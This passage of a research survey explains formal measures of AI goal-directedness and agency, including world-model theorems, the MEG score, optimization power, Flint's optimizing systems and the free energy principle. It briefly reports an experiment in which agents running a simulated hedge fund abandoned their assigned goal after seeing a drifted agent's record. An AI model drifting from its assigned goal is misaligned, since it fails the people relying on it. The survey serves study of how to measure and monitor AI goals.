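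A simplified case shows how someone can infer what an agent knows from its decisions. A doctor knows that 80 per cent of the patients on a ward have an infection, and she has to say whether each patient is infected without seeing any symptoms. She then learns that a treatment has cured a random fraction r of all patients. She should keep answering "infected" as long as 0.8 × (1 − r) is above one half, so she should switch to "not infected" at r = 0.375. Someone who knew only the value of r at which she switched could calculate the original infection rate as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

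Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of causes. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the best decisions under all such changes are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the utility, including variables the system never observes. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

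The theorem requires much more than the adaptation test, which a system can pass by responding to one change. It also covers only problems in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as diagnosis or prediction. That excludes the mouse on ice, whose choice affects its position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but don't prove it.

### Does competence at many goals require one?

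In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The system receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions in an environment it fully observes. This setup naturally describes an AI system that follows instructions. For every goal with up to n successive sub-goals, the system must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

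The proof uses goals that force an agent to choose between two predictions. For example, suppose a robot on the mouse's ice can return to the middle square after each attempt to go right. It must either signal "few" and then land on the right at most k times in 100 attempts, or signal "many" and then land there more than k times. The best robot signals "many" when k is below 75 and "few" when k is 75 or more. An observer can therefore tell that p is about 0.75 from where the robot switches, without watching any attempts.

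In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate from the system's choices has an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.75, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.065. Richens and colleagues tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow, but the average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such reconstruction is possible for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The mouse's settled habit of going right is similarly uninformative, since it shows only that p and q are on the same side of one half.

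The 2025 theorem assumes that the system chooses without randomness, but language models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to systems that randomise, provided they always succeed more than half as often as the best policy could. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over the test goals. He treats each goal as a bet. If the two outcomes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a system that falls 5 per cent short of the best possible success rate can bet on the wrong one at most 5.6 per cent of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it could bet wrongly every time and fall only 4 per cent short. The test therefore reveals little about what a system knows when the two outcomes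 are almost equally likely, and nothing about what it knows of outcomes that the test goals don't cover.

A coding assistant also observes only part of its environment. Nayebi points out that environments with different hidden workings can then produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance no longer guarantees that the full dynamics can be recovered. He proves instead that the system's memory must distinguish between histories that require clearly different predictions.

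None of these theorems is a test of agency. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses it to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions as well as a planner would. In Nayebi's version for partly hidden environments, the system places its bets through a signal that has no effect on the environment, so a system that only forecasts could also do well.

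General competence does not imply adaptation either. A frozen policy could achieve thousands of goals in one environment, and so encode an accurate model of it, but keep acting the same way after the environment changed. Richens and colleagues note that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Conversely, a mouse that only learned to follow the cheese from one side to the other would pass the adaptation test while knowing almost nothing about the ice.

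## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test gives a yes or no answer, but a mouse can pursue cheese more or less reliably. MacDermott and colleagues measure the degree with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well a random guess does.

### From a goal to a score

A goal predicts behaviour only together with some account of how well the system pursues it. MEG covers every level of competence:

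1. Choose a utility function, and list every level of expected utility that some policy could reach.
2. For each level, take the most random policy that reaches it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's choices, scoring each choice by the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave it.
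4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess.

As a formula,

MEG = max over m of the average of Σ [ln m(d given s) − ln(1/n)],

where m runs over the policies from step 2, d is the system's choice in situation s, n is the number of options, and the sum covers all the system's decisions.

A mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. In a single decision, the most random policy with a given expected utility chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The number β represents competence: the policy is random at β = 0, almost always picks the best option when β is large, and favours the worst when β is negative. At β = ln 2, the two options have weights of 2 and ½, so the policy walks towards the cheese with probability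 0.8, matching the mouse. The average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of natural logarithm). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

The sticky thermostat also scores 0.19 for keeping the room comfortable. The jammed one scores zero because it is right on only half of all mornings, and no assumed level of competence predicts its behaviour better than chance. Fixing the goal and the environment in advance therefore rules out the contrived explanation that made the jammed thermostat look like an agent.

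When a system makes many decisions in a row, an algorithm works backwards from the last decision to find the policy for a given β. It then adjusts β until the policy has the same expected utility as the real system.

### What the score ignores

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would lack this property. It would give the perfect mouse an average log probability of −0.13 for the goal of getting cheese and −0.018 for the same goal with all utilities doubled, even though doubling them doesn't change which choice is better.

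The score provably lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy that is the only optimal one scores the maximum. If the system cannot affect the utility, as with a mouse and a utility that depends only on the weather, the score is zero, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the most random of them is the uniform one.

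Because the multiplier in the first result can be negative, a mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. An assistant that reliably ruined its user's plans would score as high for helping the user as one that reliably carried them out. MacDermott and colleagues accept this but also offer a signed version of the score, which is negative whenever the system does worse than random. The signed version seems clearly better for monitoring an AI system, because whether the system pursues or avoids a goal matters as much as how strongly it does so.

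### Unknown goals, and means that look like ends

If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. For the mouse and the single variable "cheese or no cheese", there are effectively three candidates: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck before it finds the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

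The goals must also be able to refer to any instructions the system receives. Suppose a robot opens or closes a door as instructed, and the two instructions are equally common. It scores zero for every goal that mentions only the door, but 0.69 for the goal of making the door match the instruction.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about means to an end. If the mouse's choice affects its later hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, then the mouse scores at least as high for goals about cheese as for goals about hunger. The proof replaces any goal about hunger with one about cheese by giving "cheese" and "no cheese" the average utility of the hunger that follows each.

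Suppose the mouse has a 0.9 probability of being full later if it gets the cheese and 0.1 if it doesn't. If being full has a utility of 1, the two choices have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a larger β compensates for the smaller gap between them. The mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 for both goals.

A system that steers next week's events must also show up in MEG as steering tomorrow's, provided that all its effects on next week's events pass through the variables measured tomorrow. Anyone looking for goal-directedness therefore need not trace a system's effects into the distant future. But MEG cannot be used to tell whether the mouse wants cheese or wants to be full, whereas the experiments of Kenton and colleagues can, because they break the link between getting cheese and being full.

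### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, the wind blows the agent one square above where its move would have taken it. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy at each size. Another scored policies that act at random on a share of steps. The table gives the scores in nats, for the actual reward and for the best utility function the neural network found.

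| Policy | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random on 10% of steps | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random on 30% of steps | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random on 50% of steps | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random on 70% of steps | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Random on 90% of steps | 0.008 | 0.09 |

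The known-goal score falls by about half as the goal gets easier, though it rises slightly at the last step. More policies do well on an easy goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The unknown-goal score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like it is pursuing a narrower, harder goal. In the first row, the unknown-goal score is below the known-goal score, which suggests that the search missed the best utility function.

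Randomness lowers both scores, but the score for the known goal falls surprisingly far, from 37.8 to 2.4, even though nine steps in ten are still deliberate. A likely reason is that MEG's model of mistakes makes those that lose a lot of reward rare, whereas a random step is as likely to lead onto the cliff as into a harmless detour. To match the policy's low reward, β has to fall until the model is close to random, and the model then predicts the deliberate steps badly too. The error model of Orseau and colleagues would predict this policy's moves well, so the difference in error models alone should make the two tests disagree about systems that sometimes act at random.

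### Limits that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge

Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. It may also require too much computing power for large problems, though MacDermott and colleagues ran CliffWorld on a laptop.

The score depends on the situations in which the system acts, as well as on the choice of variables. The game-playing network that had learned to run right because the prize was always there gets the maximum score for seeking the prize on the training games. If the prize were on the left in half the games, it would score zero. Two policies that differ only in their first move can also end up in different parts of an environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but leave that to future work.

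"Measuring Goal-Directedness" does not start from Kenton and colleagues' framework because that framework doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw a causal diagram of the same mouse with or without mechanism variables. The mouse counts as an agent under the adaptation test only if the diagram includes them, whereas MEG gives both diagrams the same score.

### Whether the measurement is objective

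Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such score can be objective. Some of their cases are easy to answer, such as a stone in the mouse's place, or a mouse in a grid where both directions lead into the same black hole. They observe that random behaviour is also optimal in these cases, but MEG is zero in both, because the stone has only one option (ln 1 = 0) and the mouse's choice doesn't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard largely concede this for the stone, but for a grid without cheese they point out that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get. They are right that a zero can mean either that the system isn't pursuing the goal or that it has no opportunity to. Reporting the highest attainable score next to the actual one would distinguish the two.

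Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour is harder when two mice race for the same cheese. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains loops, and the computation required by game-theoretic methods for resolving them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A researcher could treat the second mouse as part of the environment and run different policies for the first mouse against it. The resulting score would apply only to the second mouse's current policy, and many of the systems people worry about interact with others that learn.

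Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goal, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because sorting points into two clusters is barely a goal and a simple classifier can miss information that is present in the weights.

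A more direct search succeeded, at least within one model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model as it wrote code for a list of small tasks. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, whose outputs encode the next task before the model starts on it. When they copied these outputs into a run in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation there in up to 96 per cent of cases. But when they prevented those heads from reading the task, the model could mostly continue, and its performance collapsed only when they did this to 250 heads. One network can therefore encode the same goal through several routes, which partly supports Rajcic and Søgaard. The goals in this study came from the prompt, and finding a goal that nobody has stated remains a harder problem.

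Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put agents into realistic simulations and observe how persistent or norm-sensitive their behaviour is, without attributing goals. They admit that such simulations may go out of date as people use AI systems differently. Researchers would also have to decide which behaviour counts as persistent, and towards what, which brings back much of the original difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, more mildly than their title suggests, that goal-based measures can be useful if their users state the assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues could accept that, since they treat a score as evidence relative to a set of variables.

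### Measurements on language models

Researchers have since measured goal-directedness in language models, mostly with quantities other than MEG. A model may fail because it is incapable or because it isn't trying, and MEG runs the two together. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by comparing a model with its own abilities:

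GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of random choices, and R* is the result the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate R* by testing the model on each part of a task separately.

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool as often as necessary. If random towers average 15 cm and the model's measuring skill would allow it to reach 17 cm, then building a 16.5 cm tower gives it a GD of (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures poorly but does its best has a GD of 1, though its mistakes would lower its MEG. An optimal policy's GD also stays at 1 when the goal gets easier, whereas its MEG falls. A system that does worse than random has a negative GD.

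Every model measured blocks less often when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued after measuring each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. A model with a low score may still have goals, because training may have taught it to finish quickly, which competes with careful measurement.

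A model may also pursue its goal sensibly on the basis of a mistaken belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate grids. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. These moves would lower the model's MEG if it were calculated on the real grid. But editing the activity in a single layer did not change the moves, so it is unclear whether the model relies on the information the decoder recovers.

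Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some grids. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards it. If we scored only the assigned goal, we would count this as noise, but a search over unknown goals might reveal that the model was drawn to the key.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the method closest to MEG. They studied the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door, and predicted its moves with the exponential rule that MEG uses for a single decision. But they fitted a value for each state to the model's choices, fixed β at 1 and looked only one move ahead. The fitted values predicted 29.2 per cent of new moves when the model had to answer at once and 45.2 per cent after it had reasoned, against 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The same method predicted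 a perfect planner's moves much better, so the method alone does not explain the low figures.

Okcu and colleagues also calculated the belief-action gap, which is how much value the model's move lost compared with the best move given its decoded beliefs. Reasoning reduced this gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. Reasoning therefore seems to align the model's actions with its values. A purely behavioural score would show this only as better prediction.

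Researchers can measure a model's consistency without naming a goal it might be pursuing instead of the right answer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the error into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that varies, so it is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors all vary. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in all the models they tested. Like MEG, this measure distinguishes reliable failure from random failure. But a model can fail reliably without pursuing a goal, for example by making the same arithmetic mistake every time.

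The models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems. The behaviour of later agents may also depend on context. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents running a simulated hedge fund kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal. A score for such an agent therefore applies only to the agent in the context tested.

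## Optimization power and optimizing systems

Two ideas older than MEG assess a system by the resulting state of the world rather than by the system's policy. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks how unlikely an outcome as good as the actual one would have been if nothing had steered towards it. In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint asks whether a physical system reaches the same few states from many starting points, even when disturbed along the way. Neither idea requires the user to mark a system's inputs and outputs. This makes both easy to apply to a purely physical description, but it also leaves the agent's location unspecified.

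### How many bits an outcome is worth

To measure a system's optimization power, Yudkowsky assumes that we know at least how the system ranks the possible outcomes. He counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached and divides by the total number of outcomes. Optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, so a system that reaches the single best of 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits of optimization power.

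Suppose the toy thermostat runs for ten days, and we record whether the room is comfortable at noon each day. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records, and a record is better if it has more comfortable noons. The perfect thermostat keeps the room comfortable at all ten noons and scores 10 bits. With nine comfortable noons, 11 records are at least as good, and the score is 6.5 bits. With eight, the score is 4.2 bits.

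The score depends on both the ranking and the list of outcomes. For a guest who stays only on the last day, half of the records tie for best, so the perfect thermostat scores 1 bit. If the records distinguish "too cold" from "too hot", there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them, and the same ten comfortable noons score 15.8 bits under the original ranking.

The choice of baseline can make the largest difference. Counting treats every record as equally likely, but Yudkowsky also allows a prior that gives each outcome its probability without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses such a default distribution throughout, so 2 bits always means a one-in-four chance of doing this well by default. Suppose nine winter mornings in ten are cold, and a thermostat keeps ten noons comfortable. If the default is a heater that stays off, each noon is comfortable with probability 0.1, and the ten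 noons score 33.2 bits. If the default is a heater that stays on, the probability is 0.9, and the same ten noons with the same thermostat score 1.5 bits.

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether to rely on such a prior. One objected that a system would then count as less of an optimizer just because the observer knew more about how it worked. Another replied that the measure reflects how much the outcome would surprise someone who believed no optimizer was present, so more knowledge changes only the surprise. A third argued that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem, because the default must already reflect that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert.

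### Bits as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky wants the bits to count as evidence, which is difficult if nobody knows the system's preferences. Any sequence of 30 coin flips is a one-in-a-billion result that some mind might have wanted. Yudkowsky therefore requires a hypothesis about a mind to shorten the total description of what happens. Stating the wanted sequence takes about 30 bits, which cancels the 30 bits saved by predicting it. Orseau and colleagues give complicated goals small weights, which has the same effect. Kosoy's later definition of agency (2023) is even harder to apply because, as Xu and Rivera note, it requires taking a maximum over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program.

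A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a more basic objection. The bits measure how probable an outcome at least this good would be without an optimizer, but not how probable the actual outcome would be with one. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 cases. The objection seems right, because a high score supports the agent hypothesis only when combined with some expectation of what an agent would have achieved. The Bayesian test includes that expectation explicitly.

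Rankings also ignore how much better one outcome is than another. With three equally likely outcomes, getting the second-best for certain scores 0.58 bits, while a coin toss between the best and the worst averages 0.79. The coin toss scores higher even if the second-best outcome is almost as good as the best.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by replacing the share of probability with a share of expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome. If the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, reaching the best scores −log₂(4/7) = 0.81 bits. But adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits, the same as the ranking alone would give. The post rejects the formula because it is sensitive to the worst outcome, although it describes the score as falling rather than rising.

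Scoring a whole course of events is harder still. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks at different moments cannot be meaningfully summed. The user can only take a quantile, such as the median rank, and which quantile to use is another free choice.

### Systems that return to a target

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of states, called the target set, from a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction. The system must keep tending towards the same target set when something disturbs it.

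One example of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. Each step subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from x. The first step takes the estimate from 1 to 1.004, and later steps take it to 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and the program still finishes at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed their data like this.

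Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, but this program's basin is smaller. Starting points from just above 0 to about 15.8 lead to 1.414, but −1 leads to −1.414, and from 100 the program overshoots further at every step. The program still qualifies as an optimizing system, since Flint accepts that every basin has an edge. But someone who tried only small disturbances would overestimate how robust it is.

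Billiard balls in motion do not qualify as an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

A system's robustness depends on how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom if someone moves it, but a barrier would stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the valley, ball and robot together are more robust. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since flipping one bit in its memory might disable it.

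A different small change to the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can redirect it to a new target and it goes on optimizing. The ball and valley without the robot are not retargetable. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells.

A process can have high optimization power without being robust, or be robust without having any. Winning a lottery at odds of one in 10 million scores 23 bits when measured by the winner's preferences, but a slight disturbance of the draw would have produced another winner. A ball rolling into a valley reliably reaches the bottom, but it scores zero bits if the default already includes gravity.

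Flint doesn't say how small the target set must be. The universe as a whole fails the test because it drifts towards disorder, and disordered states make up almost all of its possible states. That argument requires a way of measuring sets of states, so the user must make much the same choice as with Yudkowsky's baseline. The user also needs a time limit, which Flint suggests adding, because any isolated system eventually runs out of power and decays. *Robust Constraint* expresses a related idea as an inequality with an explicit time and threshold, requiring the state after t steps to be at least as good as p for every constraint in a chosen set.

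### Which part does the optimizing

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power starts from an agent's preferences, so anyone using it has already decided whose preferences count. Flint's definition of an optimizing system covers whole systems, such as a sealed chamber of builders, materials and a blueprint that tends towards containing a finished house. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system without calling it an agent.

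Removing parts one at a time to see how much less likely the good outcome becomes is not a reliable way to find the agent. In Daniel Filan's example, a person without a working liver could not earn money, so the liver would get credit for a high bank balance. Flint replies that the question of which part does the optimizing generally has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. On this view, one should ask only whether the whole system optimizes.

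That avoids an absurd conclusion about the liver, but doesn't help someone find the agent. Flint offers two partial repairs. One is duality, the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, because the robot copes if someone moves the vase, but many small changes to the robot would stop it. By this standard alone, however, the liver still seems to belong to the part that optimizes, because the person copes with many changes in the world but few in the liver.

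Retargetability is a better criterion, and Flint suggests that it may point towards something like an agent. Damaging the liver can stop the person earning money, but no small change to the liver would make them pursue fame instead, whereas a change to the brain might. But retargetability also picks out the builders' blueprint, since moving one line on it would lead them to build a different house. It identifies where a system stores its target, which may not be the part that pursues it.

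### Selection and control

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that optimization covers two kinds of process. In selection, an algorithm can try an option, see how good it is, discard it and try another. A program that searches for good settings for a neural network works this way, and only its final choice matters. In control, the system gets only one attempt. Each turn a heat-seeking missile makes affects which turns remain possible, and the missile gets no full feedback on the flights it didn't make.

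In selection, the options and the scoring rule are explicit, so an observer can compare the result with a randomly chosen option. An observer of a control system has to decide what else could have happened, and may also have to infer the goal. The toy thermostat is a controller, which is why its winter score could be either 33.2 bits or 1.5 bits.

Demski was responding to a definition from research on trained systems that might themselves be optimizers. Under that definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Plants fail this test, and guided missiles probably do too, because they steer by fixed formulas, even though they can track a target with a simple model of the world. Demski thinks systems become agent-like before they begin to search, and suggests that someone might invent a measure of "control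 power" to capture this, but does not supply one.

A chess program combines the two processes, because it has one chance to play each game but chooses its moves by search. It can do much better at one than at the other. If it picks the line of play that it rates highest out of 1,024, it has exerted 10 bits of selection, but it may still lose every game if its ratings are bad.

Demski tries several ways to make the distinction between selection and control precise. The most promising is that every choice a controller makes matters, whereas only the end result of a selection process does. But evolution by natural selection, which Demski regards as obviously selection, looks more like control on this test. Demski ends up unsure, and considers that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that some systems, such as chess programs, may be best analysed both ways. Even then,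 the baseline problem remains whenever someone analyses a system as a controller.

### Utility as a short description

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects goals with data compression. An efficient code gives likely things short labels, as Morse code does with the letter e. Ideally, a state with probability P gets a label of −log₂ P bits. Wentworth shows that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitable code.

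Take a utility function u over a finite number of states, and construct a model that gives each state x the probability

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u over all states. The label for x then has a length of log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Since log₂ Z is the same for every state, each extra unit of expected utility saves one bit on average. The number of states has to be finite because otherwise Z might be infinite.

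If a comfortable room has a utility of 1 and an uncomfortable one has a utility of 0, their probabilities under the model are ⅔ and ⅓, and their labels take 0.58 and 1.58 bits. The perfect thermostat therefore averages 0.58 bits a day, the sticky one 0.78 and the jammed one 1.08.

Wentworth splits this average into the entropy of the outcomes and their divergence from the model, which measures how much the two distributions differ. An optimizer can make the world more predictable or more like the model. The two terms are 0.72 and 0.06 bits for the sticky thermostat, and 0 and 0.58 bits for the perfect one, whose outcomes are entirely predictable but resemble the model less. If the entropy cannot change, as Wentworth suggests may be true in thermodynamics, only the divergence matters, and pursuing a goal means making the world look like a particular model.

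The saving in bits is not a measure of optimization power, however. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that it is utility in other units, so scaling up the utility function increases it. Doubling the thermostat's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged but increases the gap between the perfect and the jammed thermostat from 0.5 bits to 1 bit. MEG avoids this problem by trying every level of competence. The equivalence also does not locate an agent, because it holds for every utility function on a finite world. Wentworth notes that the same inequality could describe a system that changes over time without a separate optimizer.

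### Making the baseline part of the definition

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats an optimizer as a function that takes a starting distribution, a target value function and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 it returns the starting distribution unchanged, so stating a power requires stating a baseline. The Boltzmann version multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k × the state's value), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

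The sticky thermostat keeps the room comfortable on 80 per cent of days. If the room would be comfortable half the time anyway, the thermostat has a power of ln 4, or 1.39. In a summer when nine mornings in ten are warm, leaving the heater off would keep the room comfortable on 90 per cent of days. The sticky thermostat does worse than that baseline, so no positive power describes it.

Values of k from different kinds of optimizer are not comparable, though. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also allows an optimizer that puts all the probability on a single best state at any k above zero, while the Boltzmann optimizer only approaches this as k grows. The paper studies when pursuing a flawed value function would be catastrophic for human values, so its framework takes the target as given. Someone looking for an unknown agent would still have to find the target and decide which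 part of the world is pursuing it.

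## Markov blankets, free energy and internal states read as beliefs

Neither optimization power nor Flint's definition of an optimizing system shows where the agent is. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain, then extended it to physical systems in general. To locate an agent, its users first look for a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings. They then interpret the states inside the boundary as beliefs about the states outside. A related approach also treats internal states as beliefs, but allows them to be wrong about the real surroundings.

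### A blanket in a five-variable thermostat

A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that makes it statistically independent of everything else, once one knows their values. Adding a sensor S and a controller X to the toy thermostat gives five variables. The morning temperature M affects the sensor, the sensor sets the controller, and the controller switches the heater H. The heater and the morning temperature determine the noon temperature N:

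M → S → X → H → N, with a further arrow M → N.

In a causal diagram without loops, a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects form its Markov blanket. For the controller, these are the sensor and the heater. Suppose the sensor and the controller each copy their input correctly 90 per cent of the time. If we know only that the controller is set to "cold", the probability that the morning was cold is 0.82. If we also know that the sensor reads "cold", the probability is 0.9, even if the controller is set to "warm".

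Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. Here the sensor's state is sensory and the heater's is active. Internal states must not directly affect external or sensory states, and external states must not directly affect active or internal ones. A cell membrane is a common example, but a blanket need not be a physical boundary. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues give the example of retinal activity and eye position, which together mediate between the visual cortex and an object's location (*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, 2021).

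### From persistence to inference

The argument for reading internal states as beliefs has four steps:

1. The system persists. Its state changes according to a fixed rule plus random noise, and in the long run it settles into a steady pattern in which each state z has a probability p(z). The surprise of a state is −ln p(z), so common states have low surprise. One part of the system's motion counteracts the noise by carrying it towards lower surprise. The rest circulates among equally surprising states.
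2. The system has a blanket. Given the blanket's state b, the internal and external states are independent, and each has a most likely value.
3. Internal states track external ones. If some function takes the most likely internal state to the matching external one, an observer can interpret the internal state as a guess about the outside. The guess is a probability distribution q, usually a bell curve centred on the value that the function gives.
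4. On average, the motion reduces the variational free energy of this guess, so the internal states appear to carry out approximate Bayesian inference. Friston and his co-authors extend the argument to active states.

Variational free energy is

F = −ln p(b) + Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) / p(y given b)],

where the sum runs over the external states y (for continuous states it is an integral). The first term is the surprise of the blanket state. The second measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprise.

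In the toy thermostat, the sensor reads "cold" on half of all mornings, so the surprise of that reading is ln 2, or 0.69. Given the reading, the correct probability of a cold morning is 0.9. If the controller's state represented a probability of 0.6, the second term of F would be 0.31 and F would be 1.00. Correcting the probability to 0.9 reduces F to 0.69. Only a more typical reading would reduce F further, and getting one requires action.

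The argument needs no separate utility function because the states that a system "prefers" are the ones it usually occupies. Wentworth's equivalence between utility and description length turns a given utility function into probabilities, whereas here an observer infers preferences from given probabilities. But a system's usual states may be bad ones. The jammed thermostat overheats the room on half of all days, and the formula does not count those days as failures.

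### Whether everything becomes an agent

The conditions do not require life, a brain or a goal. For example, a stone's interior exchanges heat with the air only through its surface. If the remaining conditions hold, the interior counts as inferring the weather. Baltieri asks whether quantum systems would count as agents too, and cites *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a critique he wrote with Jelle Bruineberg and others.

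In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and his co-authors call the principle "(almost) tautological" and say it answers the question "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which, as mathematics, cannot be falsified, and which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but does help to simulate a particular ball's path. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a way of building models. It also implies that the principle alone is not a test of agency, because the principle applies to everything that persists, not just to agents.

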